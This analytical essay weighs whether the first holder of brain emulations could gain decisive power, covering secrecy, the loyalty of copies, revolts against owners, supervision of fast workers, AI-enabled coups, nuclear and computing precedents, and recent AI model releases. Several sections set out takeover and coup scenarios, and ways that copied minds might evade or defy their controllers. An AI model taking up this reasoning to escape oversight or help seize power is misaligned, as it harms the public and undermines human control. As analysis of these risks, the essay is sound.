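Even research that consists entirely of thinking is hard to divide among very many people. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers join the team, productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then install them, then test them. A project can usefully employ only so many researchers at any moment. Raising that limit takes better tools for dividing and combining work, which somebody has to invent.

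If those tools improve as quickly as the workforce grows, the usual growth models still hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, runaway progress begins later than those models predict. If they improve more slowly still, automating research may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. Nobody knows which case applies, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

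Copies of one person would be easy to coordinate in some ways, since they would start with the same training, habits and memories of the project, but they would also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. AI developers can eventually vary their systems by training them differently. A brain is much harder to alter, so an emulation project would probably have to scan many different people. That counts against Shulman's plan of running millions of copies of the most able researcher, though a mixture of a few hundred able people could avoid the worst of the problem.

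### How long the secret would last

Hanson put the lead at not much more than a year and expected information to leak throughout. He thought humans gained a vast lead over other animals mainly because other animals could hardly copy human innovations. Farmers and industrialists were far less able to keep their methods from their neighbours, and had much smaller leads.

Shulman replied that organisations quite often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. His examples were Google, the investment firm Renaissance and military projects whose staff believed in the cause. He argued that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported communism, but that it kept its secrets better from the Nazis. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humanity leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets were impossible to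 keep.

They are closer than they sound, because a few months of secrecy fits easily within Hanson's one-year lead. Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast the leader is improving. The acceleration Chan and colleagues calculate gives some idea of how much that rate matters. The table assumes the leader and its rival have equal hardware and follow the same course.

| Rival's lag | Leader's efficiency advantage when the rival starts | Advantage 17 months after the leader started |
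|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 3 times |
| 4 months | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 12 months | 13 times | 165 times |

If a spy sends the rival every improvement a month after the leader makes it, the rival is never more than a month behind, however late it started. Cutting the lag from a year to a month would reduce the leader's advantage from a factor of 165 to a factor of 3. In this scenario, protecting the software would be worth far more to the leader than any single improvement to it.

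The equations and code behind an emulation would be easier to steal than the emulation itself. An emulation that can learn takes up about 3.5 petabytes, which would take a month to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and a security team would almost certainly notice. The equations that describe how cells behave and the code that runs them would be tiny by comparison, and a rival with its own brain scans would need nothing else.

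The lead would therefore be most fragile if cell models arrived last, which is also the case that gives the leader the largest workforce. Rivals may already have scans and plenty of chips by then, and the models they lack might be small enough to email. The lead would be safer if scanning arrived last, because a rival that stole the method would still have to build the microscopes.

Rivals might not need a spy, because parts of the technology would probably leak before the whole worked. To emulate a whole brain, a team would first have to model single neurons, then patches of cortex, and then the rules by which connections change. Along the way it would publish some of its results, lose some of its staff and show outsiders what was possible. AI developers would have good reason to take whatever was useful. Flourish, a company with reported funding of $500 million, is already collecting brain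 data in search of the brain's core algorithm.

A project that kept everything secret from the beginning would have to solve one of the hardest problems in science without outside help. This is a strong argument against a lead of many years, but a weaker one against a lead of a few months, since a project could share its work for decades and then keep the last discovery to itself. Ideas from neuroscience also do not seem to have contributed much to recent AI, which suggests that partial results have so far been less useful to outsiders than the argument assumes.

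Measurements of today's AI models suggest a lag shorter than Hanson's year. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson, whose work Chan and colleagues cite, put the best open models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. That figure compares only models the public can use. A company's unreleased models may be further ahead, and its competitors can learn a lot from trying the released ones. An organisation that kept its emulations hidden would give competitors much less to study, so its lead may last longer than four months. Four months is probably about right for an organisation that rents out its emulations, because clients would quickly show everyone else what the emulations could do.

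### If AI arrives first

Shulman's assumption that a project without emulations could only hire people no longer fits how AI companies work. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's own figures, which show AI's share of the company's approved code rising from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

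A rival with AI researchers could expand its workforce by adding hardware, just as the first organisation with emulations could, and it might be further along. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could do the work of about 20 million top researchers if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The same chips would run about 87 emulations at human speed. Even on the lowest estimate, emulation software would have to become 23,000 times as efficient before the emulations could do as much research as the AI.

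AI would also help rivals catch up. Once they knew that emulation worked, they could use millions of AIs to work out how. This would shorten the lead more in writing software than in preserving, staining and photographing a brain. A rival that already had scans might therefore catch up within weeks, while one without them might still be many months behind. The first organisation could also use AI to improve its emulations, but this would give it no advantage over a rival with equally good AI.

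The first organisation with emulations might be the company with the best AI. Ord argues that when AI improves itself, the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind gets wider. If one company or government had already pulled away like this by the time emulation worked, it could probably build emulations itself or take over whoever had built them, and emulation would add to its existing dominance. If several AI developers were still roughly level, they would all have huge research workforces, so one of them would gain much less from being first with emulations than Shulman had in mind.

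Emulations would make more difference if some essential research tasks still needed a human mind. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks in a research programme, and a laboratory has 1,000 people to do the rest. In Tadepalli's model, no number of AI copies can raise the laboratory's output above a ceiling set by those people, because each kind of work needs the others. Adding 1,000 emulated people at human speed would double the ceiling. But at 20,000 chips each, they would need as many chips as the industry had sold by the end of 2025, so each emulation would first have to run on far fewer chips.

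AI would also have to remain unable to do the tasks until emulations arrived. Chan and colleagues extrapolate recent trends to suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, which would give AI about two more decades to learn the remaining tasks.

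## Whether copies would act as one group, and who would command them

Emulations are copies of people, so they could quit, leak secrets or fall out with each other. The calculations so far have ignored this and treated them as research effort that the first holder fully controls. A company that only wanted to sell emulated labour could tolerate these problems, as other employers do. A holder that wanted to dominate computing would be much more vulnerable, because the equations and code a rival needed might fit in an email that a single unhappy emulation could send.

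### Choosing people whose copies would agree

Both of Shulman's takeover scenarios in the comments under "Emulations Go Foom" start with people chosen for shared ideology or loyalty. He added that a firm might choose close friends and relatives of its chief executive. Copies of one person would start with the same aims. The project could test their loyalty far more thoroughly than any employer can test a living recruit, because it could experiment on spare copies and examine their software directly. Once it had a version it trusted, it could save that version, run many copies of it, and keep replacing them with fresh ones before experience changed their values.

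Shulman thought the copies would also have a reason to stay together, since they would expect ruinous competition among emulations if the group broke up. They could settle disagreements by voting and make the losing side accept the result.

Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He expected firms to choose people who would stay sane as emulations and could earn high wages, and he thought such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal".

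The comparison with twins is weak because twins have separate memories, whereas copies share every memory up to the moment of copying. How far copies then diverge depends on their speed. At 1,000 times human speed, two copies would have 19 years of separate experience after one calendar week. At five times human speed, which may be the most that today's chips allow, they would have five years of it by the end of a one-year lead, in which time people change but few abandon everything they believed.

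The point about ideologues is stronger. Movements often split because members who share a goal disagree about what it requires, and copies doing different jobs would see different evidence. Copies with identical values can also have opposing interests, since two copies of a selfish person will each want the same promotion. A reader of one of Hanson's later posts pointed out that copies who all put the individual first would gain little from agreeing about it. Shulman's plan therefore needs people who care more about some cause than about which copy of them benefits.

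A firm that only wanted money might not look for such people, but Shulman answered that its profits would be much higher if its emulations could act as a cartel. A firm would also want trustworthy people for its in-house research, to protect its secrets. But many employees who would never leak a trade secret would refuse to help their employer take over the world, so choosing people who keep secrets would provide only part of the loyalty Shulman had in mind.

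The number of different people the project copies matters as much as their average loyalty. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would pass every test and still betray the project.

| Different people copied | Chance that none of them is a traitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A project that copied a few hundred people to avoid the blind spots of any one person would almost certainly copy a traitor too. If it copied only one person, it would probably have no traitors, but there would be a 1 per cent chance that this person was a traitor, in which case every copy would start out as one. The project therefore could not have both a varied workforce and a very low risk of leaks. Even copying one loyal person would not guarantee loyalty for long, because copies diverge.

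### Superorganisms

The self-sacrificing groups of copies in Shulman's 2010 paper, which he called superorganisms, would have several advantages over ordinary workers. The first is that every copy could start work rested and interested, when people work much better. A group could save an emulation in that state, run a new copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

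The same willingness would help with training. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest to free their hardware. It could also protect its improvements without patents, because its members would not make extra copies of themselves when that would hurt the group.

All of this requires emulations that accept deletion. Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. He noted that the survey asked about a successor, not a copy who carries on in parallel. But some people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death, without believing that they would survive it. The project would need only a few such people, and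 it could use spare copies to check whether they meant what they said.

Shulman expected competition to help families of copies spread. If wages fell to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage in productivity would let one family outbid the others for hardware. A country that banned such families would risk falling behind one that allowed them.

He also gave a military example in which two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker loses 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people on the attacking side would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose only copies that it could replace from saved states once it had built new hardware. The example is less convincing for a holder that depends on imported chips, since the retaliation would presumably destroy its computers and power stations too.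 It still shows why threats that deter people might not deter a population that treats deletion as routine.

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that loyalty in nature and history is common on small scales and much less so on large ones. The parts of a brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. People who agree perfectly about values can still coordinate badly. Hanson also doubted that a mind's values are stored separately, where they could stay fixed while everything else changes. If they are mixed up with the rest of the mind, finding and removing differences could take a lot of work. Evolution and culture have already made people good at working in loyal teams, and he suspected that making them even better at it would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

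Hanson thought ordinary contracts could achieve most of the gains Shulman described. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its costs. Hanson's own *The Age of Em* describes most emulations as temporary copies that end after a short task, so the disagreement is not about short-lived copies. He granted that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to agree, but saw no reason to expect this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

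In a separate post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that copies of one person have even stronger reasons to cooperate than family members do. But industrial economies grew rich partly by weakening family clans, which favoured relatives over better-qualified outsiders and discouraged people from moving to new jobs. For the same reason, he expected firms and cities of emulations to avoid relying too heavily on any one clan of copies.

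These replies are good arguments against the claim that superorganisms would take over a competitive economy, but they do less to show that a single first holder could not build one. A contract protects a copy only if someone other than the copy's owner will enforce it, and a holder that ran every emulation in existence could ignore its promises. The holder also would not need to unite a whole civilisation. It might get the work of 17,500 engineers from 1 per cent of the 2025 chip stock, which is as many people as a large company employs, and Hanson agrees that companies can be quite united.

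Shulman's evolutionary argument does not much help the first holder either, because it describes many families of copies competing for hardware. While one organisation has the only emulations, there is no such competition to make self-sacrificing groups win. The holder would have to choose loyal people deliberately, so its plan depends on Shulman's 2008 argument about testing and renewal.

Hanson identified a serious weakness in renewal when he argued that Shulman's scheme would reduce innovation. A guard can start every shift from the same saved state, but a researcher who did so would forget the project's discoveries. Shulman allowed for new snapshots after a copy had learned something, but these would also preserve any change of heart. He suggested having earlier versions vet the new ones, but an earlier version might not understand what a later one had learned or why it had changed its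 mind.

The method therefore suits police officers, soldiers and inspectors much better than scientists. Shulman pointed out that a state could assign a loyal copy to watch each of its other residents, either to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny. He also described joint teams of copies from rival states that would inspect both sides for treaty violations and be reset regularly so that they could not pass on military secrets. A holder might find it easier to stay in power with loyal copies than to do the research needed to gain power.

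### Why emulations might not obey

The more united the copies are, the harder they may be to command. The superorganism Shulman describes serves its members' shared aims, and the people who own the computers may have different aims.

Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2008. He expected emulations to have the usual human feelings, including resentment of exploitation, and thought that clever emulated people who seemed nice at first might all slowly go insane in the same way. If emulations were smarter, much faster and far more numerous than their owners, he thought it unrealistic to expect them to tolerate being traded as property for more than a week of ordinary time. Hanson replied that he had not assumed they would be slaves, and asked whether Yudkowsky really could not imagine great inequality without the poor exterminating the rich.

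A week is more alarming the faster the emulations run. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience 19 years in which to become resentful and make plans. At five times human speed they would experience 35 days, and many people have tolerated a bad job for that long.

The emulated researchers could also bargain. Suppose they run at five times human speed and, after three subjective months (about 18 calendar days), stop work and demand a say in running the project. The owner can delete them and restart from the saved state, but the replacements are the same people and may well make the same decision. Each repetition uses up about 5 per cent of a one-year lead. But only the owner remembers the last strike, and can respond by changing the researchers' circumstances, making a better offer or trying a different argument.

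A project's leader might hope to avoid the conflict by being the person copied. But the scan would kill the leader, leaving no original to give orders. The investors or government that had paid for the project would then have to deal with a workforce of copies of that leader.

### Caplan's docile workers

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, argued in a review of *The Age of Em* that humans would be in much more danger than Hanson supposed if emulations really were like people. Thousands of years would pass for the emulations in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure during that year would be about 40 per cent.

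That figure requires about a hundred generations within a year. If a generation lasts 25 years, the emulations must run at about 2,500 times human speed. At 1,000 times, the same calculation gives 18 per cent a year, and at five times it gives 0.1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the risk grows only with the emulations' experience, but some of what a revolt needs, such as help from people outside, arrives at ordinary human speed. Caplan's arithmetic is therefore a good warning about very fast emulations, but it is of little use for judging slow ones.

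After publicly debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of being created. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent, which is still a high upper limit for the main defender of a peaceful transition.

Caplan expected owners to prevent a revolt by choosing whom to copy. He thought the obvious candidates were humble workaholics with little personal life, who would serve without complaint. In a later post, Caplan (2016) argued that most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not see emulations as human. Owners could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to learn how much each could do, then punish any copy that fell short. Caplan, who does not believe emulations would be conscious, thought this would be a great outcome for humans.

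In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other incentives. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the history and found that owners tended to give slaves in complex jobs more discretion and some income of their own. He found no sign that employers today or slave owners in the past put much emphasis on docility.

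Hanson has the stronger argument if the first organisation needs original research, because a researcher too timid to report a mistake would be a liability in a project that has to check thousands of shortcuts. But Hanson also conceded that if slavery were legal, one productive enslaved emulation could supply copies for a whole sector. So even if Caplan is wrong about people in general, the owner has to find only one person who is both brilliant and obedient, and history offers some examples.

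The need to recruit donors gives the emulations a little protection. The scan kills the donor, so Hanson argued in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. The organisation holding the emulations could later break its promises, but the emulations would remember what they had been promised.

Owners would also find it hard to supervise fast emulations. Commenting on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that an owner who checked on fast workers once a day would see them once every three or four of their years, about as often as a shipowner a few centuries ago heard from a crew on the longest voyages. At five times human speed, only five of the workers' days would pass between checks. At higher speeds, the owner would need other emulations or software to watch the workers, and would have to trust those watchers.

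### Whom to copy first

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, proposed a selection process modelled partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts. Volunteers from around the world, aged 21 to 65, would take personality tests, and the finalists would live with the research team for as long as the project could afford. Feygin and colleagues wanted people who were kind, disliked conflict and cared more about everyone's welfare than about power. They would exclude anyone convicted of a violent crime.

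Feygin and colleagues would also exclude the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer and whose colleagues might lose their objectivity. A further benefit, which they do not mention, is that the rule would shut out the chief executive's relatives, whom Shulman thought a firm might choose. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several people from different cultures, ideally a team of AI safety researchers who could restrain any member who went wrong. Such a group would be harder to turn into a single-minded workforce.

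But an emulation's dislike of conflict protects its owner more than it protects anyone else. Such an emulation is unlikely to start a revolt, but it may be equally unlikely to refuse an order. If the danger comes from the people in charge, the best person to emulate is someone with a record of saying no to employers.

Feygin and colleagues also asked what should happen if an emulation stopped believing in the project and refused to work. They doubted that ending it would be ethical, or that a contract could bind an emulation that had no part in signing it. The legal question is complicated by the fact that the emulation would remember signing. Until courts settled the question, whoever controlled the computers would decide what happened to the emulation.

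### Theft and secure computers

That control depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, 2014) concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights over computing time. If computing time were easy to steal, they expected emulation to destabilise relations between states. They tentatively favoured open research and open-source software because they thought computers running emulations could probably be made secure. If those computers could not be secured, openness might make matters worse.

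Efficiency gains that cut the number of chips each emulation needs would give the first holder a huge workforce, but they would also make each emulation easier to steal and give an escaped emulation more places to run. An emulation that needed 20,000 chips would be hard to steal and even harder to hide, while one that needed eight could be hidden in an ordinary server room.

Good security would prevent some wars over stolen computing, but it would also help a secretive first holder keep its monopoly and control its own emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness partly addresses this, because a holder that had published its software could not be the only one with emulations.

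### Fewer people to persuade

Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups argues that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders and staff can warn the press. If AI systems that simply obeyed did these people's jobs, a few leaders could seize power without their cooperation. The study also warns that someone might secretly make AI systems loyal to one person.

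The argument only partly applies to emulated people. Developers can train an AI system to obey, but nobody knows how to edit obedience into a brain. The holder would have to find a living person who was willing to help, and the copies would keep that person's scruples. Someone who agreed in advance might still refuse when the time came, and all the copies might then refuse at once.

Copying reduces the number of different people who have to agree to a plot. If a plot needs 1,000 different people and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, it has almost no chance of staying secret. If copies of one person can do all the work, the chance of secrecy is close to 99 per cent, at least until the copies diverge. The leaders could also choose and test that person beforehand, which they could never do with a whole army or civil service.

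Outsiders could still refuse to cooperate, including data centre owners, who would answer to their own employees and governments. This check would weaken if copies replaced people in those organisations too.

Leaders who replaced soldiers and officials with copies would lose the people who could protect them from the copies. A ruler whose army turns disloyal can sometimes call on the police or a rival regiment, but if all these forces consist of copies of the same person, they may well take the same side.

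## What firms and governments have done with earlier technological leads

An organisation with a loyal emulated workforce could still lose it to its own government. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman predicted that once a government knew a firm could run emulations cheaply, it would use national security laws to expropriate the technology. He thought it absurd to expect officials who understood the consequences to do anything else, so he wrote at length about raising money and finding computers in secret.

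Hanson replied that governments let most electronic technology develop with little regulation, so if Shulman thought they would treat emulation differently, he had to show that its effects would be much stronger. Shulman had already described some strong effects, with biological humans becoming a small minority and few of them able to earn enough to live on without subsidies. But these effects would appear only after emulations had become cheap and numerous, so a government dealing with the first firm would have to anticipate them.

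James Miller expected governments to anticipate brain emulations and start crash programmes, with the American and Chinese militaries each hurrying for fear of the other. In "Billion Dollar Bots" he hoped that if the United States were far enough ahead, China might not try to win, and the American military would not need to hurry. Something similar happened in the 1940s.

### The American nuclear monopoly

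The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. No firm had to decide what to do with them, because the government had run the Manhattan Project from the start, spent about $2 billion on it and owned the plants. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

The American lead did not make the Soviet Union give up. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police. Spies supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. This counts heavily against Miller's hope, since a rival that is years behind may respond by trying harder.

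Congress also kept nuclear weapons technology from America's allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissile material in the country and barred the commission from sharing bomb secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped design the first bombs. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

The United States did offer to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once these controls were working, the Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones they had. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted every country to ban and destroy the bombs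 before the controls were set up. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

Neither side thought it could safely go first. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while only the Americans had bombs, and the Americans would have had to disarm before they could check on anyone. Shulman's preferred solution, treaties backed by inspection, would face the same difficulty, and the difficulty would be worse if the first holder's emulations kept improving themselves during the talks. The holder would also know how to make new emulations after deleting the old ones, just as the Americans would have known how to make new bombs after destroying theirs.

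Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make nuclear weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. Russell later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, so his example supports Shulman's view that people with good intentions might seize control because they fear the alternative.

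In 2008 Miller told Hanson to ask what the mathematician John von Neumann would do, because von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. Von Neumann's best-known remark about such a strike dates from 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech.

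President Truman never adopted the idea, and it might well have failed. The United States had the parts for about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, and a team of dozens needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that bombing seventy Soviet cities would cause up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its army to stop advancing in Europe. The United States had meanwhile cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million.

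American officials also thought they had more time than they did. Groves had suggested the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The first organisation with emulations could lose its chance in the same way if it rented them out and put off deciding about control.

Scruples played a part too. Truman refused to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon and kept it under civilian control. But he never had to choose between his scruples and an easy victory, so nobody knows whether he would have given them up to win.

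Nuclear weapons could destroy a city but could not govern it afterwards or design better weapons. Emulations could do both, so the practical obstacle that did most to protect the world in the 1940s might be much smaller. The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a government would own a decisive technology and withhold it even from allies, but much weaker evidence that the government would refrain from using it.

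Hanson pointed out that emulations would also have peaceful uses. Nuclear technology does too, and in 1954, when reactors began to look commercially useful, Congress let private companies build and run them under licence while the government kept the bombs. A government might do the same with emulations, licensing firms to rent out emulated accountants at human speed while keeping emulated weapons designers for itself.

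### Britain and the spread of computing

Shulman thought Hanson's comparison with industrial Britain was far too mild, because he expected a state with loyal emulations to become far more dominant than any historical empire.

Britain at first tried to stop its industrial methods from spreading abroad. From 1718 the law forbade skilled workmen to take their trades abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and helped to rebuild the spinning machines there from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the last bans on exporting machinery in 1843, by which time British machine makers wanted to sell to foreign customers. By 1900 the United States and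 Germany were each making more steel than Britain.

Britain's lead also grew slowly. Historians now estimate that output per person rose by roughly half a per cent a year in the early Industrial Revolution. At that rate, a fifty-year head start makes a country only 28 per cent richer. The growth that Shulman described would be far faster. Hundreds of competing firms owned Britain's mills, and none could have kept the technology from the others for long.

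Hanson's comparison is less comforting than he made it sound, because a lead too small to overpower close rivals may still be enough to coerce countries that are further behind. Britain's lead did not let it conquer France or Germany, but in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 its steam-powered gunboats helped it make China open its ports, pay an indemnity and give up Hong Kong.

The history of computing has examples of several options open to the first organisation with fast emulations. British codebreakers had Colossus, often considered the first programmable electronic computer, working by early 1944, and had ten by the end of the war. The government used them only for its own work, to great effect, then dismantled most of them and kept the rest secret until the 1970s. Its lead gave it no control over the computer industry. American engineers publicly demonstrated their own machine, ENIAC, in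 February 1946.

AT&T's researchers invented the transistor in 1947, and from 1952 the company licensed it to other firms, typically for a $25,000 advance on royalties. This is the best precedent for a leader letting customers have the technology itself. But AT&T had unusually good reasons to share the transistor, because it already had a protected telephone business and the Justice Department was suing to break it up.

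IBM only leased out its punched-card machines and early computers until 1956, when an antitrust settlement required it to sell them too. It still had about 70 per cent of the computer market in the 1960s. A firm can therefore dominate an industry for decades by renting out its best product. A company that rented out emulations would reveal less about its technology than IBM did, because customers would never have the machines on their premises.

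Governments left most computing alone, as Hanson said, but they took much more interest in the parts with military uses. From about 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China. If governments treat a technology according to its effects, as Hanson's reply implied, they would take a similar interest in emulations that could design weapons or break codes.

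### What AI companies rent, restrict and keep

AI models are the closest existing thing to an emulated workforce. A company can copy a model at will, and the number of copies it can run depends mainly on how many chips it has.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders of computer networks and suppliers of critical software, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. By early June about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Later that month Anthropic released a successor as Mythos 5, for the selected organisations, and Fable 5, which anyone could pay to use. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

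The safeguards also cover *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic says this is meant to stop companies in authoritarian countries from copying its models and releasing them without safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. A first holder could similarly restrict clients who wanted help with a rival emulation.

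Anthropic kept the two forms in its next release, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. Customers can pay twice as much to get answers up to 2.5 times as fast.

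That last offer is evidence against the idea that a holder would keep its fastest workers for itself, though a speedup of 2.5 times is far smaller than one of 1,000 times. If clients will pay double for speed, the holder would also forgo more revenue for each fast emulation it kept in its research department.

Anthropic uses its models itself before and during their release. During testing, its engineers used the 5.2 models for software migrations that Anthropic says would otherwise have been infeasible. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and Anthropic was investigating strong drug candidates for nine of the fourteen proteins they had targeted. Meanwhile, the public version passed most biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic gave a sensible safety reason for this and planned to give some outside biologists access within weeks. But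 a company that only wanted a head start in drug design would have done the same, so outsiders could not have inferred Anthropic's motive from its behaviour.

Renting also lets the supplier see what its clients are doing. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to detect misuse, and promises not to train new models on it. An organisation that rented out emulated lawyers and engineers would learn far more about its clients' business, because the emulations would remember the work they did.

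Hardware limits what a company can rent out. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to take the model out of its ordinary subscriptions after about two weeks and put it back when it had enough capacity. If the first organisation with fast brain emulations had few chips, it would also have to ration access, and each chip it kept for research would make customers wait longer.

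Other companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run the model, and the company can't take it back. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025, and Alibaba has done it with many of its Qwen models. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, but not those of GPT-5, the stronger model it released the same week. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had built its AI reputation on publishing weights, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish.

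Publishing has mostly been a strategy for companies that are behind. A follower has less to lose from giving its model away, and can win users and undercut the leader's prices by doing so. If emulation followed the same pattern, the first holder would rent out access to its emulations, and the second or third might publish theirs. The monopoly would then end soon after the followers caught up, even if the first holder wanted to keep it.

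This evidence is better than anything from 1945 or 1800, but it comes from companies that all had close competitors. None of them could withhold its technology for long without losing customers and investors. Anthropic's first Mythos model came closest to being something only one company had, and most customers waited about two months for a comparable model, half the roughly four months by which the best open models trailed the best closed ones. An organisation with no competitor in sight might make customers wait much longer.

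### When governments step in

On 12 June 2026, days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government directed Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to American nationals, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. This excluded many of Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented and cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos for every customer to be sure of complying.

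Anthropic obeyed the order but warned that the precedent could freeze the release of any new model, according to Nachez's *Anthropic forced to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access. By November it was selling the successor to all eligible users, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

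A government used its existing powers to stop the commercial release of a leading AI model within hours, over dangers much smaller than those Shulman described. This is the best evidence so far for his view that a private firm would not be left to choose. But the government did not seize the model or put its own managers in charge, and the company was soon selling again.

The order also stopped Anthropic from renting its models to anyone, at least for a while, but its American staff could still use them. A government that fears foreign access will restrict release first, so its intervention could push a firm that wanted to rent out its technology towards keeping it in-house. If an emulation project had scanned foreign citizens, an order like this might also cover its own workforce.

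Governments have also taken stakes in technology companies. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants into shares. Since 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor has owned 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, a large AI developer that owns TikTok. The stake carries the right to appoint a director. In March 2025 the news site The Information reported that some of DeepSeek's employees could no longer travel abroad freely. In July 2025 the American defence department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

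This falls between Hanson's and Shulman's predictions. Governments have become customers, shareholders and censors of AI companies without taking them over. Miller's crash programmes have not appeared in the form he expected, since private companies have paid for most of the AI build-out. One explanation is that officials can get much of what they want from a private firm through contracts and export controls, while its investors pay. The first organisation with emulations might therefore stay private in name while its government decided who could rent them.

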